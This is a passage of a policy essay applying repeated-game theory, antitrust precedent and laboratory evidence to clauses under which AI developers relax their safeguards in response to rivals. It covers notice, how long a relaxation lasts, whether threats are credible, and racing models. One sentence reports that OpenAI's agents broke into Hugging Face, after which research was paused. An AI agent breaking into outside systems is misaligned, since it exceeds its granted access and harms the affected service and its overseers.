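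A competitor-conditional clause could give plaintiffs similar evidence. If B publishes a promise to keep its safeguards as long as A does, and A then publishes the same promise, a lawyer could call B's promise an offer and A's an acceptance. The plaintiffs' theory of harm applies much better to a promise to hold back than to a notice of relaxation, since relaxing usually brings products to customers sooner.

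The riskiest part of the notice clause is the offer to cancel the relaxation. In 1992, the US Justice Department sued eight airlines that announced fare increases in advance, alleging that they withdrew or changed the increases depending on how rivals reacted and so were in effect bargaining over prices. The airlines settled and accepted limits on such announcements. B's offer to keep its safeguards if A restores its own has the same structure, though it concerns protection against disasters instead of fares. An offer to cancel if A delays its next release would be much more dangerous, because B would be bargaining directly over when customers get a product. Payment for joint testing is a safer way to make up for a lapse.

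A safety motive may not be a defence under antitrust law. A society of engineers banned its members from competitive bidding because, it said, low bids would lead to unsafe structures, and in 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected that justification. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites the case as a reason not to let agencies weigh safety against lost competition. Another points to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards.

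Most of the Chamber's experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that existing routes leave AI companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption at once. The request also seems to have grown. Amodei wrote of a narrow waiver, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies approaching Congress and regulators for a broad one.

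Without a waiver, a developer can still reduce the risk by how it gives notice. It can publish the notice to everyone at once instead of talking privately to the rival, pass confidential evidence through the evaluator, and leave out prices and release dates. It can also press for regulation, since even the plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for rules.

The developer can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a proposed plan. Several of the Chamber's experts recommended this route, and one stressed that the department would have to answer promptly. A company with a 30-day notice period could not wait for a letter after a rival had breached, so it should submit the clause for review in advance.

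## How long a relaxation lasts

After the notice period, the developer lowers its safeguards, and the clause needs a rule for when to restore them. The period during which safeguards stay relaxed in response to a breach is called the punishment phase. Under tit for tat, this phase has no set length, because B restores its safeguards one quarter after A does. A drafter can instead fix the length in advance, at anything from one quarter to forever.

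### Forever, or just long enough

Under the harshest rule, the grim trigger, both sides keep their safeguards until one relaxes, and then neither ever restores them. In 1971, the economist James Friedman showed that such a threat lets firms cooperate without an enforceable contract, as long as they care enough about future profits.

Suppose both developers in the running example relax fully for the whole phase. A gains 2 points in the quarter it breaches, then earns 1 point instead of 3 in each quarter of the phase.

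| Length of the phase | Cost to A in today's points | A's net result | Lowest weight on next quarter that deters A |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1.8 | +0.2 | None below 1 |
| Two quarters | 3.42 | −1.42 | 0.62 |
| Three quarters | 4.88 | −2.88 | 0.54 |
| Forever | 18 | −16 | 0.50 |

A one-quarter response was enough under tit for tat, where A had already restored its safeguards and lost 4 points while B relaxed alone. It is too short here because A stays relaxed as well, which halves its loss.

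A relaxation of two quarters is long enough to deter A from deviating. Under a grim trigger, where the relaxation is permanent, A would lose nine times what it gained, but the extra severity matters only for a rival that values next quarter at between 0.50 and 0.62 of this one. Fudenberg and Maskin proved in 1986 that punishments of fixed length work in two-player games generally. If the players are patient enough, they can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the other could force on it. After a deviation, each player limits the other's payoff as much as it can for a fixed period, and then both return to cooperation.

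### What false triggers do to a long phase

Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) studies a cartel whose members cannot see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls if somebody cheats or if demand is weak. When the price drops below a set level, every firm abandons its restraint for a fixed number of periods and then returns to it. Nobody cheats in this equilibrium, so weak demand triggers every price war. The firms still fight these wars because excusing low prices would invite cheating. In a separate study, Porter found a similar pattern of breakdown and recovery in an American railroad cartel of the 1880s.

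Developers that can't see each other's safeguards face the same problem. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a false trigger in each quarter when both have full safeguards. On average, they keep full safeguards for 20 quarters before a false trigger occurs. If each relaxation lasts two quarters, safeguards are relaxed for 2 of every 22 quarters, or about 9% of the time.

| Length of the phase | Share of quarters relaxed in the long run | Each developer's expected total |
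|---|---|---|
| Two quarters | 9% | 28.4 |
| Four quarters | 17% | 27.3 |
| Eight quarters | 29% | 25.9 |
| Forever | 100% | 23.8 |

Under the grim trigger, there is an even chance that safeguards are gone for good within three and a half years. False triggers also weaken deterrence slightly, because A now risks a relaxation phase even if it complies. With two-quarter phases, A loses 3.0 points from a breach instead of 3.42, which is still more than the 2 it gains.

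A fixed phase works only if both companies know when it began. The cartel's members know because they all see the same price. Developers would need a shared verdict or a published notice that gives the starting date. Without one, A might restore its safeguards while B thought the phase had another month to run.

### Short and severe, or long and mild

A drafter can trade a relaxation's length against its depth. *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) sets out a general theory of the harshest punishments that players can credibly threaten. A player who breaks the agreement faces a prescribed sequence of moves, which restarts if that player refuses to go along with it. *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005) quotes an earlier paper of Abreu's on cartels, in which two-phase punishments are central. The firms first do each other serious damage for a short time and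 then return to cooperation, and the prospect of cooperating again gives them a reason to endure the damage.

A short, severe phase can deter as well as a long, mild one, and it gives up less protection. If both developers relaxed by only 25% of the full level, A would lose 0.5 points per quarter, and the phase would have to last 14 quarters for A to lose as much as it would in two quarters with no safeguards. Each developer would then give up the equivalent of 3.5 quarters of full safeguards instead of 2, because A gives less weight to later losses.

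The phase can be shorter still if A keeps full safeguards while B relaxes. A loses 3.6 points from a single quarter of this, slightly more than from two quarters in which both relax. A has a reason to accept it if refusing restarts the phase. If A accepts, it earns −1 this quarter and 3 in each later one, worth 26 points in all. Refusing now and accepting next quarter earns it 1 point this quarter but is worth only 24.4 in all. Accepting matches contrition, the rule under which a company at fault accepts one response without retaliating.

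Under Abreu's theory, the best response is the deepest relaxation available, which a floor rules out. If B keeps a floor of 0.3 and A has none, A loses only 0.8 points a quarter while both are relaxed, so the relaxation must last four quarters instead of two. If A restores its safeguards while B's remain relaxed, A loses 2.8 points a quarter, and one quarter is still enough. A drafter who wants both a floor and a short relaxation should therefore give the offender a reason to restore its safeguards first.

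### How people punish in the laboratory

In *Strategy Choice in The Infinitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Dal Bó and Fréchette had subjects first play the game and then choose a plan to play the last 15 matches for them. In some sessions the menu of plans included tit for tat, the grim trigger and a fixed phase whose length the subjects set. The shares below are for two versions of the game, one with a 90% chance that each round would be followed by another and one with a 95% chance.

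| Plan | 90% chance of another round (34 subjects) | 95% chance (36 subjects) |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 24% | 25% |
| Grim trigger | 21% | 6% |
| Grim trigger after two bad rounds in a row | 6% | 14% |
| Fixed phase | 9% | 0% |
| Always defect | 18% | 19% |

Only 5 of the 162 subjects who used the menu, counting three other versions of the game, chose a fixed phase. The three in the table chose one, two and ten rounds. In their version, a player gained 18 points by defecting and lost 7 in each round of mutual defection, so a phase had to last at least four rounds to deter defection, and only the ten-round phase was long enough.

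In the longer game, support rose for the more patient version of the grim trigger (p = 0.01) and fell for the ordinary version, though the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest that people may be less willing to begin a long punishment when they expect the game to go on.

These subjects saw each other's moves exactly, so the experiment can't show how long people would punish if they might be mistaken about a move. In the noisy experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, the patient grim trigger earned the most at payoffs like the running example's. But those games lasted eight rounds on average, so even permanent punishment was short.

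The popularity of tit for tat is more useful to a drafter. The strategy lets the offender end the punishment by cooperating, and it requires no counting. About 85% of the plans in the 90% game depended on nothing earlier than the previous round. A company with a calendar and a legal department, though, can handle a fixed date more easily than a student in an experiment can.

### No end date in either policy

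OpenAI's section 4.3 has no expiry or review date, but its requirement that OpenAI "keep" its safeguards more protective than the rival's could limit how long a relaxation lasts. If the rival restored its safeguards, OpenAI would have to raise its own to stay ahead. But nothing requires OpenAI to check the rival again, and if the rival only partly restored its safeguards, OpenAI could stay just above that level indefinitely. Lowered safeguards could also carry over to later models, because OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards from one deployment to the next.

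OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has no competitor clause, but its requirement to document the foreseeable conditions under which the justification for accepting a model's risks would no longer hold is worth copying. For a relaxation, the obvious condition is that the rival has restored its safeguards. Under the framework, OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models, but it can skip the update if a model's capabilities have not materially changed. Keeping a safeguard relaxed after the rival has restored its own would not change the model's capabilities, so OpenAI could skip the update even then.

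Anthropic's Appendix A has no end or review date either. Anthropic's commitment to delay when it is in the lead lasts until it no longer believes its lead is significant, and Anthropic itself makes that judgment. The Risk Reports come closer to a scheduled review. As long as Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve each new report, so Anthropic has to make the argument again at least twice a year. It does not specify what would happen to a model already in use if they refused.

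Anthropic aims to make a strong attempt to ensure that "ongoing (as opposed to temporary)" changes to the safeguards in a Risk Report do not significantly increase risk. It does not define "temporary", so it could keep a relaxation outside this commitment by continuing to call it temporary. An expiry date would make clear when a relaxation stops being temporary.

### Giving the rival a reason to restore early

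A fixed two-quarter phase deters A from breaching, but once the phase has begun, A has no reason to restore its safeguards before it ends. The next table compares the fixed phase with tit-for-tat, under which B restores its safeguards one quarter after A does. Each entry is A's net result from a breach that lasts at least one quarter.

| When A restores its safeguards | B relaxes for two fixed quarters | B restores one quarter after A |
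|---|---|---|
| Right after the breach quarter | −4.84 | −1.60 |
| One quarter later | −3.04 | −3.04 |
| Two quarters later | −1.42 | −4.34 |

Under the fixed phase, A does best to wait until B is about to restore. A then goes without safeguards for three quarters and B for two. If B's response depends on A's conduct, A does best to restore at once, and each company goes without safeguards for only one quarter. The public is much better off under the second rule.

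That rule fails if the breach never happened, because A then has nothing to restore and B's relaxation could continue indefinitely. An expiry date solves this but creates a loophole if the relaxation can't be renewed. Suppose B could respond only once to a given breach, for two quarters. A could stay relaxed, earn 1 point in each of those quarters and 5 in every quarter afterwards, and raise its total from 30 to 43.2. B therefore needs the right to renew while A remains relaxed.

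### Who has to prove what at the deadline

Often nobody will be sure at the deadline whether A has restored its safeguards. Whatever A has done, B earns 2 points a quarter more by staying relaxed, so when in doubt it will be tempted to assume that A is still relaxed. The clause should therefore require B to restore its safeguards unless the evaluator confirms that A is still relaxed.

OpenAI has used defaults of this kind in its own work, applying the cautious outcome unless somebody proves that it is unnecessary. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it paused some research and examined each workload separately before letting it resume. It also expects staff to pause an activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a top-priority security alert is false.

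The weakness of this default is that A could stay relaxed and refuse to admit the evaluator. A refusal is better evidence after a confirmed breach than before one. Suppose half of all offenders have restored their safeguards by the deadline. With the refusal rates assumed earlier, 80% for careless companies and 40% for careful ones, a refusal raises the probability that A is still relaxed from 50% to 67%. The 40% rate should also be lower now, since a company that has restored its safeguards loses 4 points for every extra quarter that B stays relaxed. If only 10% of such companies refused, the probability would be 89%. A drafter could reasonably let a refusal justify one renewal, but not a second.

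> A relaxation under this clause ends after 90 days. We may renew it for another 90 days only if an independent evaluator finds, on new evidence, that the rival's safeguard was down for more than fourteen days of the current period. If the evaluator has reached no finding by the last day, we will restore our safeguard. If the rival refuses to admit the evaluator, we may renew the relaxation once.

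The finding covers the whole period, so A can't avoid a renewal by restoring its safeguards the day before the deadline. The evaluator would have to start its review as soon as the relaxation began, because confirming the original breach may have taken about three months. If the finding came late, B would restore its safeguards and could treat the finding as a new trigger.

A minimum length matters as much as a maximum. If B copies three-quarters of A's relaxation, relies on the outside check and gives 30 days' notice, its response must last about 87 days to cancel A's gain. If B ended the response after a month to win praise for restraint, it would lose most of the deterrence. B may also not want to keep the response going that long.

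### Harm that outlasts the phase

An expiry date limits how long a safeguard is relaxed, but the effects can last much longer. Nobody can recall stolen or published weights. Customers may also train their own models on the answers they collect while a filter is down, a practice called distillation, and they will still have those models when the filter returns. OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan says that advanced AI capabilities "tend to diffuse quickly" as techniques spread and competitors adapt.

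For harm that can happen within one quarter, such as theft of the model weights, the number of relaxations matters more than their length. With a 5% chance of a false trigger each quarter, the chance of at least one mistaken relaxation within five years is 64%, whether each lasts two quarters or forever. Limiting each relaxation to two quarters reduces the time spent relaxed to 9%, but does very little to prevent theft.

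The drafter should therefore limit the phase to steps the developer can reverse, such as loosening a filter or giving more customers access to a restricted feature. OpenAI treats publishing a model's weights as a significant change that can require a new assessment, but section 4.3 does not exclude it as an adjustment.

A rival's irreversible step causes a different problem. If A publishes the weights of a model without safeguards, it can never restore the safeguards. Under the renewal rule, the evaluator would find every 90 days that A's safeguard was still down, so B could renew its relaxation forever, turning a finite phase into a grim trigger.

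Here the drafter can tie the relaxation to models instead of dates. A's published model makes B's filter less useful only on models that are no more capable, and B will presumably soon have a better one:

> If a rival has published a model's weights, we may relax safeguards only on models that are no more capable than that one, and only the safeguards against kinds of misuse that the published model already makes possible. The relaxation does not carry over to any later model. We will not publish weights, or weaken their protection, under this clause.

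B could then keep the relaxed safeguards on its older model for as long as it sold that model, but each new, more capable model would start with full safeguards. A would still face some pressure, because B could sell its older model with fewer restrictions. That pressure would fade as customers moved to newer models, so this wording is a weaker deterrent to publishing weights than the renewable 90-day response is to an ordinary breach.

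## Whether a threat to relax would be carried out

A company can decide in advance who confirms a breach, how far it will relax its safeguards and for how long, and still choose not to relax them when a breach occurs. Relaxing them adds to a danger that the company itself shares. After a breach, both companies may therefore prefer that the safeguards stay in place, and a rival that expects this has little reason to avoid a breach.

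Under the two-quarter response from the previous section, once A has relaxed for a quarter, both companies must go without safeguards for two more. Each would earn 1 point in each of those quarters and 3 points in every quarter after that, which is worth 26.2 points. Restoring full safeguards at once would be worth 30 points to each. A can therefore suggest that they skip the response, and B gains 3.8 points by agreeing. A keeps the 2 points it made from the breach and can breach again next year.

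### Threats that both sides would cancel

Game theorists used to ask only whether one player, acting alone, would want to back out of a punishment. The two-quarter response passes that test, because a company that restores its safeguards while the other stays relaxed earns −1 instead of 1. In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) asked whether players who can talk to each other would back out together. They call a plan weakly renegotiation-proof if it passes the older test and none of its stages is worse for both players than another. The two-quarter response fails because both companies prefer the stage in which they keep their safeguards to the stage in which they relax them.

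Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray independently arrived at the same definition. The requirement is weak because it doesn't consider that the players might switch to a different plan altogether. Farrell and Maskin's stronger version rules out a plan if, at any point, both players would prefer to switch to another weakly renegotiation-proof plan.

How much cooperation survives renegotiation depends on whether one player can be punished without hurting the other. Farrell and Maskin found that when two firms compete on price, full collusion is weakly renegotiation-proof only if each firm gets almost a third of the profits. If the firms choose quantities instead, a ninth is enough. In a variant of stone-paper-scissors where both players lose if they pick the same thing, no cooperation survives.

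### Making the offender restore first

Farrell conjectured in 1983 that renegotiation would destroy cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma too. Van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, proved that cooperation can survive renegotiation if the players are patient enough. A reviewer of the 1989 published version called Farrell's conjecture "spectacularly wrong". In van Damme's solution, the player who punishes always profits from doing so.

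In the running example, this is the one-quarter response from the previous section, in which A makes up for its breach by keeping full safeguards while B relaxes. The table shows each company's prospects from the quarter after the breach onward.

| What happens next | A's prospects | B's prospects |
|---|---|---|
| They let the matter drop | 30 | 30 |
| A restores and B relaxes for one quarter | 26 | 32 |
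| A refuses for a quarter, then accepts | 24.4 | 29.8 |
| Both relax for two quarters | 26.2 | 26.2 |

A would like to cancel its penance, but B would not agree because it earns 5 points in that quarter instead of 3. A accepts the penance because refusing would only postpone it. Counting the breach, A still ends up 1.6 points behind.

The penance rule deters any rival that a permanent collapse of safeguards would deter. B still gains 1.5 points from responding even if it copies only three-quarters of A's relaxation.

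A could pay B to skip the penance quarter, since together they would earn 6 points without it and only 4 with it. B would accept anything above 2 points, and A would pay up to 4. If A bargained B down to 2, the payment would cost A only 1.8 in today's terms, and A would end up 0.2 points better off for having breached. B should therefore announce in advance that it will not settle for less than about 2.2 points.

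The harder problem is that B relaxes its safeguards after A has restored its own. The response B would be most willing to carry out is therefore one that OpenAI could hardly justify under section 4.3, as the section on notice explained.

### A punisher that fears the danger more than the offender

B's 2-point gain from responding already accounts for some danger to itself. Now suppose that each quarter in which a company drops its safeguards also carries a chance of a disaster that ends both companies' business. B's prospects from the next quarter on are worth 27 points, so B will respond only if it thinks the chance of disaster is below 2 ÷ 27, or about 7.4%.

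If A sees the same danger, this does little harm, because A would also expect to lose by breaching, with 2 points to gain and the same 27 at risk. It matters more when the companies disagree. Suppose A puts the chance of disaster at 1% and B puts it at 10%. A expects to gain 1.7 points from a breach if B doesn't respond, and B expects to lose 0.7 points by responding. A less cautious company can therefore exploit a more cautious one if it knows how great the other thinks the danger is.

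A company that also cares about the victims of a disaster will back down sooner. If B counted the loss as 270 points instead of 27, it would respond only if the chance of disaster were below 0.74%. So the more conscientious a developer is, the less believable its threat to relax. Section 4.3 partly avoids this problem because OpenAI may relax only if the overall risk of severe harm does not meaningfully increase. That condition weakens the response, as the first section explained, but makes it easier to believe that OpenAI would carry it out.

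B has another reason to hold firm because A has just broken its word. *Reneging and Renegotiation*, a reply to the 1989 definitions, assumes that players distrust the promises of someone who has already cheated. In some games this allows much more cooperation than Farrell and Maskin's approach, though in others it rules out efficient outcomes. In the example where B fears the danger, letting the breach go is 0.7 points better for B than responding. But B would lose about 6 points from a second breach next quarter, counting the added risk. If responding would prevent a second breach, B should respond when it thinks one is more than about 12% likely.

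Farrell and Maskin describe two proposals in which the original plan keeps some force after the players have agreed to drop it. Peter DeMarzo's lets any player insist on returning to the plan at any time. An AI company could imitate this by giving its board or an outside trust the right to insist on a published response. Geir Asheim's makes the private deal to drop the plan risky. B could pretend to forgive A, relax anyway, and then insist on the original plan. Under that plan, neither company would have carried out the agreed punishment, and neither would be punished for failing to. Both proposals make a threat more likely to be carried out, which has drawbacks as well as benefits when the threat is to lower safeguards and the breach may have been a mistake.

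### Racing as the threat

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) build the shared danger into the game. They wrote the paper after Amodei and other company leaders called for a slower pace in September, and they asked when profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention.

Two firms each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1 that the firms cannot change. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can strike at any moment and would end both firms' profits for good. Widening the gap never lowers the rate of disaster, and pausing does not remove the danger until the threshold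 catches up.

Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a lower rate β. Development has no direct cost, and the firms ignore harm to outsiders. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that cared about that harm would find it easier to slow down.

One possible pattern of behaviour is racing, in which both firms always go at full speed. Another is pacing, in which a firm that is behind races until it catches up. Under pacing, the leader may race to a chosen distance above the threshold, but then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. When both firms are at the threshold, they advance together as fast as safety improves.

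Which pattern can last depends on two cutoffs. If both firms race instead of pacing, capability grows faster by 1 − *g*, and each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If one firm slows down and its rival does not, the firm that slows gives up the full (1 − *g*)α in profit growth, because its rival's progress keeps cutting into its profit as fast as before. The table uses values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations (α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5). The disaster rate is the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold exactly as attractive as it is when the danger changes along the way.

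| Disaster rate | Patterns that can last | What the threat of a race does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only | Nothing, because both firms prefer to race |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing | Holds the firms to pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing only | Little is left for it to do, because endless racing is no longer an equilibrium |

In the middle region, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down on its own. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a disaster rate of 0.9 and a leader slightly ahead. If the rival will pace once it has caught up, the leader's pause leads to lasting safety. If the rival will race whatever happens, the leader races too, because racing at once earns it 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit, while pausing until the rival draws level earns it 0.3396.

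Anthropic's commitment to delay while it has a significant lead resembles the leader's pause. In the model, the leader pauses only if safety is not too far behind, and otherwise races forever. Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain. With *g* at 0.9, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. Pacing is also easier to sustain when firms are more patient. A higher risk of disaster helps too, because a firm that fears disaster more gains more by avoiding it.

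In a related laboratory game by Fernández Domingos and Han, two companies that always develop safely expect 59 points each. Two that never do expect 68 each, before accounting for the risk of losing everything. At a 10% risk, that falls to 61.2, so both do better by racing. At 60%, it falls to 27.2, and the race becomes a social dilemma. Participants were only slightly safer at 60% than at 10%, so the theory's cutoffs may be less sharp in practice.

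Fudenberg and Koh also study an explicit threat, in which both firms pace until one departs from the plan, and then both race forever. If the disaster rate never exceeds the upper cutoff, the threat sustains pacing whenever both firms earn at least as much by pacing as by racing. The threat is credible in the older sense, because neither firm would want to stop racing while the other continued.

A threat to race forever is harder to sustain if the firms can renegotiate. If they discover a departure early, while they are still close to the threshold and nearly level, both would earn more by waiting for safety to catch up than by racing forever. They would therefore have good reason to call off the race, and a firm that foresaw this would be less afraid to depart. The pacing pattern holds up better because the firm that is behind races only until it has caught up. In the model, this catch-up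 racing adds no danger because the danger depends only on the leader, but a real company that dropped its filters while behind would still be helping people misuse its AI.

Restraint that suits the firms may not be safe for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh show that, for some values in the middle region, both firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. If safety advances quickly and the firms discount the future heavily enough, the chance of disaster still has an upper limit in every equilibrium, because one firm can pause and rely on the other's fear of losing everything.

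### Capabilities that a rival cannot see

The model so far assumes that each firm sees the other's progress at once. Fudenberg and Koh then let a firm develop a model internally for a fixed time before deploying it, and only deployed models produce profit, create danger or become visible to the rival. A firm can now race in secret. By the time its rival finds out and races too, the first firm has a lead the rival cannot close.

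The table shows the longest delay at which pacing still holds, calculated with Fudenberg and Koh's formula. It assumes the same profit figures as before, a discount rate of 3, and a danger that is constant above the threshold. A delay of 1 is the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability.

| Disaster rate | Longest delay at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
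| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

Just above the lower cutoff, even a short period of secrecy undoes cooperation. At or above the upper cutoff, each firm holds back because of the danger, whatever it knows about the other. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain from committing to reveal internal progress, and suggest doing so through embedded evaluators such as METR. Their result is also a reason for a clause to cover models that a rival has built but not released, as OpenAI's does, provided somebody can see those models.

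### What people do when they can talk afterwards

Laboratory evidence on renegotiation is mixed. *An Experimental Study of Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Embrey, Fréchette and Stacchetti, 2016) compared efficiency with renegotiation-proofness for players who see only a noisy shared signal. *Credible communication and cooperation* used a two-stage game to test the worry that talking undermines threats. Subjects' messages helped cooperation more when they could talk only before the game than when they could also talk between the stages. This fits the theory, since players who know they can talk again later have less reason to believe what others say they will do.

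An experiment on price collusion suggests otherwise. Threats to punish cheating did the most to establish collusion, but collusion was even more likely when subjects could renegotiate. Subjects often admonished cheaters strongly, and this itself seems to have punished them, at little loss to the subjects doing it. A call between A and B after a breach might therefore be less comfortable for A than the theory assumes.

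The theory has done worse in larger groups. *Renegotiation Proofness and Climate Agreements* tested its predictions that cooperation rises with the cost of contributing and that the number of cooperators does not depend on group size, and found very little support for either. The first prediction follows from the need for willing punishers. A punisher saves the cost of its own contribution, so a higher cost makes it more willing to punish.

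The same arithmetic limits a group of AI developers. With seven developers, A's penance would need at least four of its rivals to relax, as the section on numbers showed. If exactly four do, each gains 2 points from relaxing and loses 2 because the other three relax, so it is indifferent between punishing A and cancelling the punishment. If all six relax, each earns 1.67 points instead of 3, and everyone would rather cancel the punishment. Farrell and Maskin doubted whether their definitions suited more than two players, because some players might strike a deal without the rest.

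### Responses that leave safeguards in place

Any response deters A if it would make A lose more than about 2.2 points next quarter and B is willing to carry it out. B therefore does not have to threaten anyone's safety.

| Response | What it costs A | What it costs B | Effect on the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxing safeguards | Customers, and a share of the added danger | Nothing, unless B fears the danger | More danger |
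| Ending commercial cooperation | A supplier or partner | Its side of the same deal | Little |
| Naming A in public | Customers, recruits and trust | Almost nothing | Better informed |
| Customers moving elsewhere | Revenue | Nothing, and B may gain sales | Little |

A threat to withhold cooperation can be hard to believe for the same reason as a threat to relax. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) studies groups that expel members who cheat. If the group would rather not shrink, expulsion also hurts the remaining members, so a member tempted to cheat may doubt that they would go through with it. The paper shows that the threat can still promote cooperation. AI companies could, for example, exclude an offender from joint research or stop selling it computing power. They should not cut it off from warnings about attacks, which protect the public as well as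 the company. Each company should also decide for itself, because a joint boycott could break antitrust law.

Publicly naming A does B so little harm that B has no reason to cancel it, but it may not hurt A much either. If A lost 0.5 points a quarter to bad publicity, the publicity would have to last six quarters to outweigh the gain from one breach. A company with a poor reputation, or one that sells mainly to people who dislike restrictions, might lose nothing.

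Customers can make a breach more costly for a developer. A bank or government agency could write into its contracts that it will stop buying from a developer after a confirmed breach, though it too would be tempted to overlook the breach if it liked the product. *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement* (Ali, Miller and Yang, 2017) studies arrangements in which many partners punish a player who cheats one of them. If everyone can see what each player does, the possibility of renegotiation does not weaken the punishment. The same is true when conduct is private, if one party deals with many others who can talk among themselves. A published verdict from an evaluator would help here too, since customers could act on it as easily as rivals.

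A more ambitious approach keeps the threat but changes what happens when somebody carries it out. In 2021, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed that people who leave a conflict to representatives can sometimes change the representatives' instructions to replace every possible outcome with one that is at least as good for both sides. They call this a safe Pareto improvement, "safe" because nobody has to predict how the representatives will behave.

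A and B could do something similar with their clauses. Whenever the clause would let B relax fully for a quarter, A would lose 4 points and B would gain 2. A could instead pay 4 points, with 2 going to B and 2 to safety testing that every developer can use. Both companies would have the same gains and losses as if B had relaxed, so A would be just as deterred and B just as willing to enforce the rule. No safeguard would be relaxed, even if the evaluator had made a mistake. To make sure A paid, the companies could lower the payment to 3.5 points and let B relax only if A refused.

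Replacing the threat to relax with a payment works only if A's managers fear the payment as much as the relaxation. If they feared a cascade, they might breach more readily once a breach only cost money. B would also profit from accusing A, so an independent evaluator is essential. Sending the whole payment to shared testing would remove that motive and lower the antitrust risk, and B would still gain nothing by letting A off.

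> When an evaluator confirms a rival's breach, we will publish the finding. We will relax our own safeguards only if 30 days pass without the rival both restoring its safeguard and paying the agreed contribution to shared testing. We will not waive this response in private.

### The case that only parity deters

Some would object that none of these substitutes gives B back what it lost. A company that relaxes first may win customers, data and computing power that it uses to build its next model, and bad publicity or a fine leaves it ahead. On this view, a response will deter only if it lets B catch up, and B can catch up only by working under the same loosened restrictions as A. Anthropic's argument that a developer which falls behind loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier supports this objection.

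The objection is right if leads last. If A's 2-point gain lasted for two quarters instead of one, it would be worth 3.8 points, more than the 3.6 that A loses from one quarter of penance. If it lasted forever, it would be worth 20, and a modest fine would not offset it. A fixed penalty therefore has to be larger the longer the lead lasts, and nobody knows how long that will be when they write the clause.

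But relaxing doesn't necessarily restore parity either. In Fudenberg and Koh's model with hidden development, the rival races as soon as it discovers the breach, and the offender keeps its lead because it is racing too. Parity returns only in the pacing pattern, where the leader waits. B could therefore ask A to hold back its next release until the advantage has gone, which would restore parity without lowering anyone's safeguards, though B cannot compel A to agree.

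Governments have stronger means. Fudenberg and Koh cite proposals under which the United States and China would restrain each other by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. This would also hold the leader back rather than speed up the follower, but a company can't lawfully do it, and an attack on a data centre could start a much more dangerous conflict than the one it was meant to prevent. A less drastic way to make a leader wait is a law that lets a regulator delay the release of a model whose developer has breached a shared standard. B would then not have to decide whether to carry out a threat.

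## Restoring safeguards after a downward cascade

An expiry date restores safeguards when only one developer has relaxed them, but it can fail after a cascade. Suppose A and B have both dropped their safeguards under the renewable 90-day rule. At each deadline, each company may renew its relaxation because the evaluator finds that the other's safeguards are still down. Both can therefore follow their clauses without restoring their safeguards.

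Full matching keeps two companies at whatever level they have reached. If both have fallen to 0.4, each sees the other at 0.4 and stays there. A matching rate below 1 would raise both as far as their measurement errors allow, but tit for tat would not. If A restores its safeguards for one quarter and then goes back to copying B, the two start to alternate, because B copies A's restoration while A copies B's relaxation. To avoid this, A has to keep its safeguards up for a second quarter even though B had none in the first.

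Trying to restore safeguards is well worth it. With no safeguards, each company earns 1 point a quarter, worth 10 in total. If A restores its safeguards for good and B follows a quarter later, the total is worth 26 points to A and 32 to B. B gets more because it went second, so each company would rather the other went first. Suppose A plans to restore its safeguards next quarter at the latest. A does better to wait if it thinks there is more than a 44% chance that B will go first this quarter, and the same reasoning applies to B.

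### Osgood's steps

The psychologist Charles Osgood worked on the same problem in the nuclear arms race. His book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) proposed graduated reciprocation, usually known by its acronym, GRIT, in which one side starts to reduce tension alone:

1. Announce the plan. The side that moves first states publicly that it wants to reduce tension, and describes each step before taking it.
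2. Make a small concession that the other side can check.
3. Invite a response without demanding one. The other side can choose what form its response takes.
4. Continue for a while regardless. A suspicious opponent will probably take the first concession for a trick, so the first side carries out its announced steps on schedule even if nothing comes back.
5. Answer exploitation in proportion. If the other side takes advantage, resist just enough to restore the earlier position, then carry on with the plan.
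6. Enlarge the steps when the other side returns them.

Osgood did not want either country to gamble its survival, so each had to keep its ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack, whatever concessions it made. A floor similarly keeps a developer's most important safeguards out of the bargaining.

### The evidence for graduated reciprocation

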